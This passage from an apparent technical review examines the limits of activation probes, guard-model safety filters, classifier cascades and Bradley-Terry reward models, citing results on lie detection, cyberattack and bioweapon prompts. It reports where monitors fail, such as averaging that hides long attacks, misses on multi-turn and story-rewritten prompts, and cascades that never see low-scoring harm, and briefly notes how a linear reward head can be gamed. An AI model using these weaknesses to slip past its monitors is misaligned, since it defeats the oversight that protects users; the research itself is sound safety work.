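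A probe's offset acts as one extra dimension, in which every point has the value 1. The lie example has four points, and its two inputs plus the offset make N = 3. The formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14, so a linear probe can fit 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The two it can't fit are the lie labels and their reverse.

In high dimensions, such exceptions are very rare at first. A probe that reads 4,096 numbers has N = 4,097. It can fit every labelling of up to 4,097 examples in general position and exactly half of the labellings of 8,194. At about 9,000 examples, it can fit fewer than one in a quadrillion. Checkervarty's synthetic training set had 590 conversations, far fewer than 4,097, so a probe of this width could fit it even if the labels came from coin tosses. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites several studies that found this effect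 in practice, with linear probes scoring well on control tasks with random labels.

High training accuracy can hide a mismatch between a linear probe and the concept it is meant to detect. In Lee and Kondor's test with two ±1 variables in 64 dimensions, linear probes scored at chance because the examples occupied only four points, which aren't in general position. If each example also had a little random noise in every coordinate, as real activations do, a linear probe could classify 60 training examples perfectly by exploiting the noise, but its AUROC on new examples would still be 0.5.

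The result would look like ordinary overfitting, so a natural response would be to collect more data. With thousands of examples, the training score would no longer be perfect, but the score on new data wouldn't improve.

### Polynomial probes

A polynomial probe extends a linear one by adding products of two activations, then of three, and so on. Lee and Kondor give a theoretical reason for this extension. They prove that, under mild conditions, if two models produce identical outputs through a final linear layer, their last-layer activations differ only by an affine map, x → Ax + b, where A is an invertible matrix. The choice of coordinates is therefore partly arbitrary. They argue that a family of probes shouldn't depend on this choice, so if the family can compute a score in one set of coordinates, it should also be able to compute it in the others.

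Polynomials up to a fixed degree meet this condition, since substituting Ax + b into a polynomial doesn't raise its degree. Lee and Kondor prove the converse, that any finite-dimensional space of continuous functions that is stable under every affine change of coordinates is either trivial (only the zero function) or the set of all polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are the case of degree 1.

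The theorem applies only to spaces of probes, which must contain the sum of any two of their members. Two-layer neural networks of a fixed width don't form a space, because adding two of them generally gives a wider network. But they are also stable under affine maps, since their first layer can absorb the change, so the theorem doesn't show that polynomials are better than small neural networks. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that the symmetry is exact only at the last layer.

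A probe can need a high polynomial degree. On a circle, a polynomial of degree d changes sign at most 2d times. Separating odd-numbered months from even-numbered ones around a circle of twelve takes twelve sign changes, so it requires degree 6. Lee and Kondor tested similar alternating patterns that required degrees from 2 to 8. Probes one degree too low performed at chance, while those with the required degree scored between 0.985 and 0.995 on held-out points.

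The main obstacle to using a full polynomial probe is its size. With 4,096 activations, it has 4,097 coefficients at degree 1, about 8.4 million at degree 2 and about 11.5 billion at degree 3. Cover's formula also applies to these coefficients when the products of activations are in general position, so a full quadratic probe could fit almost any labelling of several million examples.

Practical polynomial probes therefore allow only a few products of weighted sums. In the agreement test described earlier, Lee and Kondor's single-product probe beat the linear one by 16.8 to 20.0 AUROC points across three Pythia language models. These gains are close to a best case because agreement is a product by construction, all three models have under half a billion parameters, and the probes started from the scores of simpler probes. Probes fitted to the raw activations did 20 to 32 points worse than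 the single-product probe.

Lee and Kondor also tried a task closer to oversight, in which the probe should flag a model that complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. The label is again an exclusive-or, here of the prompt's risk and whether the model refused. The linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.906 and the single-product probe 0.976. A linear probe can evidently do well on an exclusive-or when the cases aren't evenly balanced or the underlying scores are graded.

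*Beyond Linear Probes* applies polynomials to harmful prompts. Its truncated polynomial classifier computes a score from the activation vector x:

s = w₀ + w · x + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ · x)ᵏ

The linear probe is the part before the sums. The index k runs from 2 up to the chosen degree, and r runs from 1 to 64 in the main experiments. Each u is a learned direction and each λ a learned weight. For a model with 5,376 activations per layer, the degree-5 version has about 1.4 million parameters, while a full polynomial of that degree would have nearly 40 quadrillion. Training starts with the linear part, freezes it, and then adds one degree at a time, so the classifier still works if it stops early.

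The early-exit rule uses a confidence setting τ between 0 and 0.5. After adding the terms of each degree, the system turns the current score into a probability. It stops if the probability is at most τ or at least 1 − τ, and otherwise goes on to the next degree. With τ = 0.2, for example, the system computes higher-degree terms only for prompts with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. In tests on Gemma 3 27B, this often matched the full polynomial while using little more compute than a linear probe. Developers can use the same idea to decide when a probe should pass a case to a larger classifier.

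Early exit only helps if the linear part is unsure about the cases it gets wrong. When the model in the lie example believed 90% of the training statements, the linear probe learned to output 0.9 or 0.1 for every input, including the 10% it misclassified. With τ = 0.2, all those cases would exit at the first step, and the product term that could correct them would never run.

The measured benefits on harmful prompts are small. Across four models, the degree-5 classifier raised the F1 score on the test set by between 0.04 and 1.35 points over a linear probe. The gain in accuracy reached 10% for some categories of harm on some models, so a linear probe can be too simple for one category even when the average gain is small. A quadratic probe can also generalise no better than a logistic one, as the results on unfamiliar lies showed.

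### Combining scores across tokens

All the probes in *Beyond Linear Probes* take as input the average of a prompt's activations over its tokens. A probe therefore gives two prompts with the same average the same score, whatever the degree of its polynomial. Pooling, the rule for combining activations across tokens, limits a probe's capacity separately from the scoring function.

Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens, and a probe gives one of them a score of +10 and each of the others −1. The average is (10 − 9,999)/10,000, or about −0.999. A harmless prompt in which every token scores −1 averages −1.000, and ordinary variation between prompts would be much larger than that difference. For the average to rise above zero, the single token would need a score above 9,999. The maximum score separates the two prompts clearly, since it is +10 for the first and −1 for the harmless one.

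Kramár and colleagues compared pooling rules for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on shorter inputs. For the long-input tests, they embedded prompts in large amounts of code, and the resulting harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe and pooling rule | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
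|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Attention, highest 10-token window | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| 20 separate maxima, added together | 0.0% | 82.14% |

The probes in the first two rows are both trained with the average and differ only in how the system combines the scores afterwards. The moving-average version keeps a running value, replaces it at each token with half the old value plus half the new score, and reports the highest value it reaches. In the example above, the running value would jump from −1 to 4.5 at the harmful token. The linear direction was evidently good enough to find most of the long attacks, but the plain average had hidden them.

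The moving average also raised many more false alarms, probably because longer prompts give it more chances to cross the threshold. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt would trigger a false alarm about 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt about 59% of the time. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds on short prompts, which would hide the problem. The last row of the table shows the extreme case.

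An attention probe takes a weighted average, using weights it computes from the activations, so it can learn to emphasise suspicious tokens. But the weights must add up to 1. If the probe gives the harmful token e⁵ (about 148) times the weight of any other token, the harmful token gets 60% of the total weight in a 100-token prompt, and the pooled score is about 5.6. In a 10,000-token prompt, it gets only 1.5% and the score falls to about −0.84, so a setting that works well on short prompts can fail on long ones.

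However, when Kramár and colleagues added long prompts to the attention probe's training data, its miss rate on long attacks fell from 87.88% to 1.34%. They conclude that attention probes have the capacity for long inputs, which means the probe's class was large enough and the original failure came from a distribution shift. Training then took 22 times the resources. For their further experiments they selected the probe in the fifth row, which computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and reports the highest. Harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can't lower that maximum, so the probe needed no long prompts in training.

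An automated search produced a similar result. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to try about 2,500 probe designs. They chose two of these designs for further testing, and both used a form of maximum. This work informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

Better pooling left other weaknesses. The ten-token-window probe still missed 26.25% of attacks spread over several conversation turns and 42.46% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. No design was best on every test set. Kramár and colleagues therefore conclude that architecture isn't enough without diverse training data, although their main results test only one change to the data, which was adding long prompts to the attention probe's training set. This nearly eliminated the probe's misses on long attacks, but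 it still missed 29.34% of the multi-turn attacks, down from 35.91%, and 35.50% of the rewritten ones, down from 43.39%.

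## Small classifiers as safety filters

A safety filter has to judge a request or a reply from the words alone. It may fail because it is too small to compute the concept, or because it never receives the text that the concept depends on. A larger filter can fix only the first problem.

### Missing input and missing capacity

A chatbot's reply, "Yes, combine them and leave the mixture overnight," is harmless if the user asked about flour and yeast, but it may be dangerous if the user asked about two chemicals. If this reply appears in 1,000 conversations, 20 of them harmful, a filter that reads only replies must give all 1,000 the same score. It can either block them all, with 980 false alarms, or miss all 20 harmful ones. A larger filter would have the same problem, but even a very small one might tell the cases apart if it also read the question.

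Anthropic's earlier filters had this limitation, since one classifier read the user's prompt and another read only the model's reply. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first, then checks the prompt and reply together as the model writes the reply. The exchange classifier was their standard prompt classifier, built on the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, without any special training. Testers trying to get past both systems in a bounty programme found 13 serious weaknesses in the old system in 695,000 queries (0.0187 per thousand) and 2 in the new one in 226,000 (0.0089 per thousand).

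This is weak evidence for the wider input. If both systems had the same underlying rate and queries were independent, a gap at least this large in the new system's favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The change also increased capacity, because the old system used a smaller model to read the replies, and it raised the cost by about 50%.

In *AgentHazard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) varied input and size separately. Their benchmark has 2,653 tasks for AI agents that operate a computer, and each task divides a harmful goal into steps that look ordinary on their own. They tested guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Each guard received the first step alone, then the first two, and so on up to the full list. The table gives the share of tasks that each guard flagged.

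| Guard model | First step | First three steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 2.3% | 11.5% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion | 1.4% | 9.5% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 0.9% | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 4.1% | 22.0% | 27.0% |

Within the Qwen3Guard family, showing the guards every step instead of just one raised detection 7- to 19-fold, while a 13-fold increase in parameters made almost no difference.

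Feng and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is training data, not capacity. Llama Guard's lead over a Qwen3Guard model of the same size fits this. But the guards read only descriptions of the tasks, not the agent's actions or their results, so some evidence of harm may have been missing. The test also contained no harmless tasks, so it can't measure false alarms or show whether Llama Guard is more accurate or just flags more tasks overall.

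A filter's design can also limit the input its classifier receives. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware on two small guard models, describes a common way to handle long texts. The system cuts the text into overlapping windows, classifies each one separately, and flags the whole text if any window looks unsafe. With windows of 1,024 tokens, two passages further apart than that never appear in the same window, so a guard model of any size can't detect harm that depends on both.

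### Reusing the guarded model

The capacity a detector needs also depends on what it starts from. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared separate text classifiers with detectors that reuse the guarded model's computation. The separate classifiers came from the same model family as the guarded model and used about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute to run. The researchers trained all the detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which requested information about building biological weapons. Every detector received only the prompt as input.

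The detectors were scored with a version of AUROC that puts false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale. The range from 0.1% to 1% therefore counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%, which suits a filter that must rarely raise false alarms for ordinary users.

| Detector | Extra computation, as a share of the guarded model's | Performance compared with separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|
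| Linear probe, plain average over tokens | 0.1% | Below the 0.6% classifier |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Linear probe after an added question about harm | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Guarded model with its last layer retrained | 4.25% | Slightly above the 25% classifier |

The compute figures in the middle column are illustrative because Anthropic doesn't publish its models' architectures. By the table's figures, the best linear probes performed at least as well as a classifier 2% the size of the guarded model. Pooling alone accounts for the gap between the two probes that use the least compute.

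Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one gave no clear improvement, so one trainable layer was enough for this task when the layers beneath it belonged to a large model. A complete separate model a quarter of the size did slightly worse. On held-out examples resembling the training data, the partly retrained models had a clearly higher average penalty than fully trained models that did equally well on the final test. The large model's features seem to have helped mainly with unfamiliar prompts, so a developer who relied on the held-out examples would have underrated the partly retrained models.

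These comparisons cover one topic and one family of models. The final test included about 2,500 prompts from people attacking other classifiers, but nobody had attacked these detectors directly. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model being attacked. The small classifiers might also improve with longer training, which would reduce the advantage of the reused layers.

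### Guard models of different sizes

Comparing unrelated guard models is a poor way to measure the effect of size. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) tested their company's 0.3-billion-parameter guard against six others with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The scores below are average F1.

| Guard model | Parameters | Prompts | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 87.7 | 82.7 |
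| WildGuard | 7 billion | 88.0 | 82.4 |
| NemoGuard | 8 billion | 84.6 | 75.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 88.7 | 84.1 |
| LlamaGuard4 | 12 billion | 82.5 | 70.8 |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 69.6 | 66.5 |

The largest guard came last, but size is not the only difference between GLiGuard and the others. GLiGuard processes the whole text in both directions, while the others process it from left to right, and most of them had different training data. WildGuard may be the fairest comparison because its developers created the dataset that GLiGuard was trained on. Their average scores are almost the same, but on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that look dangerous, GLiGuard scored 74.3 and WildGuard 94.7. Zaratiana and colleagues list sensitivity to harmless trigger words as a problem still to fix, so GLiGuard may rely partly on vocabulary.

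*HaloGuard 1.0* tests the effect of size more cleanly, because its developers trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters and one with 4 billion on the same 1.2 million examples. The smaller model's average F1 across seven benchmarks was 90.9, and the larger model's was 92.1. The developers then reviewed 1,420 errors and attributed about half to wrong labels in the benchmarks. After they corrected those labels, the scores on English prompts were 95.3 and 95.9, so a fivefold increase in size added about half a point. They used their own safety policy to decide which labels were wrong, which favours their own models. The report's tables also conflict on what the larger size improved. In one table the larger model misses less harm and raises slightly more false alarms, and in another it does the opposite.

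In a multilingual test, the smaller of the two HaloGuard models flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 22.1% in English. The larger one flagged 60.7% and 16.1%, so the gap hardly changed. The developers attribute this gap to thin training data in Indic languages. That is plausible, but they would have to add the missing data and retrain to confirm it.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, found larger gains from increasing guard size. They tested guards on prompts, replies, and reasoning traces, the intermediate text some models write before answering. The table shows the F1 scores of the smallest and largest guards in each family.

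| Guard family | Parameters (billions) | Prompts | Reasoning traces | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3 | 1 → 8 | 48.4 → 73.1 | 52.9 → 63.1 | 51.0 → 66.0 |
| ShieldGemma | 2 → 9 | 49.4 → 60.5 | 53.9 → 59.0 | 50.4 → 57.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 → 8 | 85.5 → 88.4 | 71.8 → 75.7 | 81.5 → 83.6 |
| PolyGuard | 0.5 → 8 | 83.5 → 91.2 | 65.9 → 82.6 | 68.7 → 84.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6 → 8 | 88.2 → 88.3 | 76.6 → 84.3 | 81.7 → 86.1 |

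The larger guard scored higher in all 15 comparisons, though PolyGuard's gain isn't purely due to size because its small and large versions use different base models. YuFeng-XGuard's larger version was no better on prompts but scored 7.7 points higher on reasoning traces, where most guards had their lowest scores.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested guards on 1,445 prompts and found instead that the smaller guard was more accurate in each of the first two families in that table.

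| Guard model | Accuracy | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3, 1 billion | 59.9% | 57.6% | 35.9% |
| LlamaGuard-3, 8 billion | 48.4% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 62.4% | 44.9% | 5.7% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 54.7% | 32.2% | 4.1% |

Young suggests that larger guards may overfit or memorise benchmark patterns. The last two columns point to a simpler explanation, at least for LlamaGuard. Both larger guards flag fewer prompts of every kind, and because almost two-thirds of the prompts were harmful, flagging less often lowered accuracy.

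A rough calculation can separate the effect of a guard's threshold from its ability to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. If the scores for the two kinds of prompt followed bell curves of equal width, the LlamaGuard figures would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.65 for the smaller model and 0.79 for the larger. On that assumption, the larger model is the better detector, but its threshold is too high for this test. The same calculation gives about 0.85 for the smaller ShieldGemma and 0.82 for the larger, so the larger model is still slightly worse. The wording of the instructions could easily account for this difference, since the smaller ShieldGemma's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% across seven prompt templates.

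Size may also affect which kind of error a guard makes. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards on 1,220 agent actions with known labels, translating only the user's request, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. They also measured how much each guard's verdicts varied without translation.

Only guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters had statistically significant losses of recall. The largest loss was 7.4 percentage points, for Nemotron Nano 9B in Amharic. Open guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters kept their recall, but several blocked more harmless actions, by up to 5 points. Demirkiran and Ernstberger call this a tendency rather than a threshold, because one guard with 7.6 billion parameters also blocked more harmless actions.

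A good translation keeps nearly all the information in a request, so a guard that loses recall after translation is failing to use information that is still there. The smaller guards may lack the capacity to handle several languages, or their training may have included too little text in those languages. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest guard, gave the same verdicts in every language, but it also gave the same verdicts when the researchers withheld the request. Its verdicts were stable because it did not use the request on this benchmark, so their stability is not evidence that it can judge requests equally well in all five languages.

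### Why the results on size disagree

The most likely explanation is that different things limit the guards in these tests. A larger guard can reduce only the errors that come from limited capacity. If the smallest model can already do the task, as seems to be true of YuFeng-XGuard on prompts, a larger one has little left to improve. If the training data lack a type of harm, or the input omits the evidence for it, guards of every size will fail in much the same way. A larger guard should do better when the data and input are adequate but a small model can't make full use of them, as may be the case when judging a long reasoning trace.

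Results from the Qwen3Guard family, which appears in two of the tests, support this explanation. Its largest model beat its smallest by 2 to 4 points on every part of TRACE, but the two were level on AgentHazard, so the extra capacity evidently helped with only some tasks. Many of the gains are only a few points, so differences in thresholds, instructions or label quality can hide or reverse them.

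To test the explanation above decisively, researchers would train several sizes of one base model on the same examples, give them all the same complete input, and set each threshold to produce the same false-alarm rate. They would then add many more examples of the hardest cases and train every size again. If the explanation is right, size should make little difference to recall on the hardest cases in the first round but a clear difference in the second. The closest test so far is HaloGuard's, which used only two sizes and one dataset.

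### Cascades

A developer doesn't have to settle on one size. In a cascade, a cheap detector checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a more expensive one. Cunningham and colleagues describe the cascade that Anthropic had built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 by January 2026, which works in four steps:

1. As the model writes its reply, a linear probe scores each token from the model's activations. The activations for the reply also depend on the prompt, so the probe's input covers the whole exchange.
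2. The system keeps a running average of these scores. While the average stays below a threshold, the reply continues as normal.
3. If the average passes the threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads the text.
4. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier, and refuses if the result is high enough.

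An alarm from the probe leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so the system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe. Anthropic ran the cascade on real traffic throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which scored conversations without blocking them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, about 110 times the 0.05% that the whole system would have refused. To reach 0.05% on its own, the probe would have needed a much stricter threshold and would have missed more harm.

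The savings are easy to work out. If the first stage costs c₁ per conversation, the second costs c₂, and the first stage escalates a share f, then the average cost is

c₁ + f × c₂

With c₂ set to 1, Anthropic's previous cascade, the two-stage text filter described earlier, used about 0.43 units of compute (c₁ of about 0.33 plus f of about 0.10). The probe uses almost no compute itself and escalates 5.5% of traffic, for a total of about 0.055. This is about an eighth as much, which matches the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

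The reported reduction in compute is 40-fold relative to the single exchange classifier that read everything. The previous cascade had already cut compute by a factor of 5.4, and the probe cut it by another factor of 8. But part of the first reduction came from a newer, more efficient second-stage classifier, which used a third as much compute even without a cascade. The 40-fold figure therefore reflects both routing and better engineering.

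The system that uses the least compute has a refusal rate of 0.05%, far below the 0.38% of Anthropic's first published system but slightly above the rates of the single exchange classifier (0.038%) and the previous cascade (0.036%). Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 queries to this system, compared with five in 569,000 for the previous cascade. With so few cases, the two may well be equally robust.

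Combining a probe's scores with a text classifier's helps because the two make different mistakes. On about 7,000 jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Averaging the probe with the Haiku classifier let fewer attacks through than averaging the two text classifiers. The researchers chose the weights on the same test set, which inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

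A cascade can perform better than either of its classifiers alone if they make different mistakes. If the second classifier would wrongly flag 0.1% of all harmless conversations, but the probe sends it only 5% of them, then the cascade wrongly flags 0.005%, assuming the errors are independent. The developer can then lower the second classifier's threshold to catch more harm without exceeding the original false-alarm rate. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues saw some improvement like this in their 2025 tests, but they caution that it may disappear if attackers learn to avoid the first stage. A harmful conversation that the probe scores too low never reaches the second classifier, so the cascade misses it and leaves no record of the miss.

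Designers can also give a simple first stage an easier concept to detect. In OpenAI's system, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, a fast classifier checks only whether a conversation is about biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute then looks for harm. A topic is usually much easier to detect than harmful intent, and the first stage only needs to pass on nearly all the harmful conversations.

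A cascade adds capacity where it seems most useful, but gives the classifiers no more input to work with. Both of Anthropic's stages examine a single exchange, so neither can detect a plan that looks harmful only across several separate conversations.

Fast filters also have a theoretical limit. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that if time-lock puzzles exist, then for some language models, every prompt filter that runs much faster than the model will fail to distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. Time-lock puzzles are quick to create but take a set amount of computing time to solve. The proof uses a specially built model, so it doesn't imply that current models are this hard to filter, and it doesn't apply to monitors that read the model's activations.

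## Preferences that a single reward score cannot express

A reward head outputs one number per response. Some patterns of preference can't be expressed this way, no matter how large the network is or how much data it is trained on.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Developers usually build a reward model out of a language model. As Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, describe it, they remove the final step that produces probabilities for the next token and put in its place a single layer, or a very small network, with one output. The head usually reads the activations at the last token, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A linear head, as described earlier, applies its weights w to the activations h:

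r = w · h

The formula omits the offset, which makes no difference here because training uses only the differences between scores.

The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, each with a label for the one that a person preferred. The Bradley-Terry formula turns two scores into the chance of each outcome:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts w, and usually the layers beneath it, to minimise the average of −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is logistic regression on score differences. Since r_A − r_B equals w · (h_A − h_B), a linear reward head is a linear probe on the difference between two activation vectors.

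If people's choices follow the formula for some set of scores, fitting the formula to enough data recovers those scores. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) traces this result through a long line of statistical work. But the formula is restrictive because it requires odds to multiply. If A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 2 to 1, then A has to beat C by 4 to 1, or 80% of the time.

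### Cycles

Suppose response A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. Any lead the scores give A over B, or B over C, adds to A's lead over C, even though C usually beats A. Because the three responses are in symmetrical positions and the penalty is convex, the scores that minimize it are equal, and they predict a 50% win rate for every pair.

The average penalty is then 1 bit per comparison, the same as for a coin toss. A model that could give each pair its own probability would reduce the penalty to 0.918 bits, so the scores achieve none of the possible 0.082-bit reduction. As in the lie example, a cruder rule gets more answers right than the best fit does. Ranking the responses A, B, C predicts five ninths of the comparisons correctly, while a model that could represent the cycle would predict six ninths.

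This can happen even when every rater is consistent. If a third of raters rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, their pooled comparisons form exactly this cycle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that a single person's choices can also form a cycle when different attributes decide different comparisons.

A larger network or a nonlinear head doesn't help, because any set of numbers has an order. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) observes that scoring several attributes separately and combining them into a total has the same limit. This does little harm in the example, though, because none of the three responses has a better claim to be the best. Equal scores are therefore a fair basis for choosing among them, and fail only to predict which one wins a particular comparison.

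### Hidden groups

In a more worrying failure, the highest score goes to a response that most raters would reject. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The data contain the same number of comparisons for each pair and don't record who made them.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Prediction of the best-fitting scores |
|---|---|---|
| A with B | 60% | 42% |
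| A with C | 60% | 78% |
| B with C | 100% | 82% |

The best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, so B ranks above A even though 60% of raters prefer A to B.

This happens because, at the minimum of the penalty, each response's total predicted wins must equal its total actual wins. The actual totals are 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for A, 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 for B, and 0.4 for C. A response with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so the scores must follow the same order as these totals. This total is called the Borda count, after an eighteenth-century voting rule.

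Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this in general. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects the raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as a rater's identity or the instructions a rater followed. Under their theorem, if every pair of responses is equally likely to appear, the fitted Bradley-Terry scores rank the responses by Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score, so enlarging such a model wouldn't change the ranking. A less flexible model can rank them differently.

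A single score could have expressed the order A, B, C, which agrees with the majority on every pair, but it can't express the percentages. B always beats C, so by the multiplication rule A would have to beat C almost always too, yet A beats C only 60% of the time. Training fits the percentages as closely as it can, and here the closest fit puts B first. The order also depends on the mix of comparisons. Without C in the data, A would lead B by about 0.41, so adding a response that neither group ranks first is enough to reverse the top two.

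B may not be the wrong choice, however, since no rater puts it last, while 40% put A last. Comparisons don't record how strongly people feel, which Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate with a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the reward model scores that information low, even though it may greatly help the few who need it.

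No preference model, whatever its capacity, can reliably tell from comparisons alone which of two responses is better on average, because comparisons record which response each rater prefers but not by how much. If half of the raters gain 3 from choosing B over A and the other half lose 1, B is better on average. If half gain 1 and the other half lose 3, B is worse. Raters split 50–50 in both cases, so the comparison data are identical.

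### A distribution instead of a score

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose is for the reward model to output a distribution of scores for each response. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Another version assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores.

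A mean and a standard deviation for each response are enough to model the 60/40 example. Suppose C has a mean of 0 and B a mean of 0.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.1, while A has a mean of 26 and a standard deviation of 100. The formula then predicts that A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C over 99.9% of the time, which nearly matches the data. A's large standard deviation marks it as divisive. Ranking by the mean puts A first, while a cautious developer who ranks by the 1% quantile (the score that a response has a 99% chance of exceeding) would put B first and A last. The distributions let the developer choose between these rules, though they don't settle which is right, whereas a single score allows only one ranking.

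The main experiment used HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which raters judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. At first, reward models could infer from the prompt which standard applied, so the researchers hid it by having GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B with one, two or ten outputs and tested them on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, each pair containing one safe and one harmful reply.

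| Reward model | Harmful reply scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten probabilities, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten probabilities, ranked by 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The richer output did worse than the single score until the researchers combined it with the cautious rule. It was also useful for diagnosis. In the mean-and-spread version, differences between responses' means accounted for 89% of the variation in scores with helpfulness labels alone and 77% with harmlessness labels alone. With both, the share was only 53%, which correctly indicates a hidden disagreement.

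Cycles remain a problem because the method draws the two scores independently, as if a different rater judged each response. In the bell-curve version, the response with the higher mean always wins more than half the time, so a cycle is impossible. The version with ten probabilities can produce a cycle, as specially numbered dice can. But three independent scores can't each beat the next more than about 62% of the time, so this version can't represent a cycle in which each response beats the next in two thirds of comparisons.

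### What a linear head adds

The limits described so far apply even to a reward model that can give each response any score. A linear head has further limits because its scores can only be weighted sums of the activations.

Suppose h records only a reply's length, and every rater ranks a medium reply (length 2) first, a long one (length 3) second and a short one (length 1) third. A linear head's score can only rise or fall with length, so the medium reply can never come first. A positive weight on length gets two of the three comparisons right, and the Bradley-Terry fit gives a weight of about 0.76. With that weight, the model predicts that the long reply beats the medium one 68% of the time, though every rater prefers the medium one.

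If every rater prefers A to B, unrestricted scores always rank A above B, because A does at least as well as B against every other response and so has the higher Borda count. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that when rewards are linear in fixed features, Bradley-Terry fitting can rank B above A even if every rater prefers A. This can happen even when each rater's own ranking is one that some linear reward would produce, so it doesn't require tastes as awkward as those in the length example.

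Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, report a more recent result that polynomial rewards of limited degree have the same flaw. Their own method lets the reward for each training response deviate from the linear score, but penalises these deviations as well as any comparisons the linear part gets wrong. On a real dataset, the resulting linear reward violated 16.12% fewer unanimous or majority preferences than an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit.

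These results assume fixed features, so they are less worrying for ordinary reward models. Developers normally train the layers beneath the head too, and those layers could learn a feature such as "suitable length" that removes the difficulty. The results apply more directly when those layers are frozen.

Linearity also lets one quality make up for another. If h moves a distance t along a direction v, the score changes by t(w · v), whatever else h contains. So a linear head can't reward polish only when the facts are right, unless earlier layers have already combined the two. Moving h along any direction that raises the score can make up for poor quality, and training rewards the policy for doing so.

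### Editing directions out of the head

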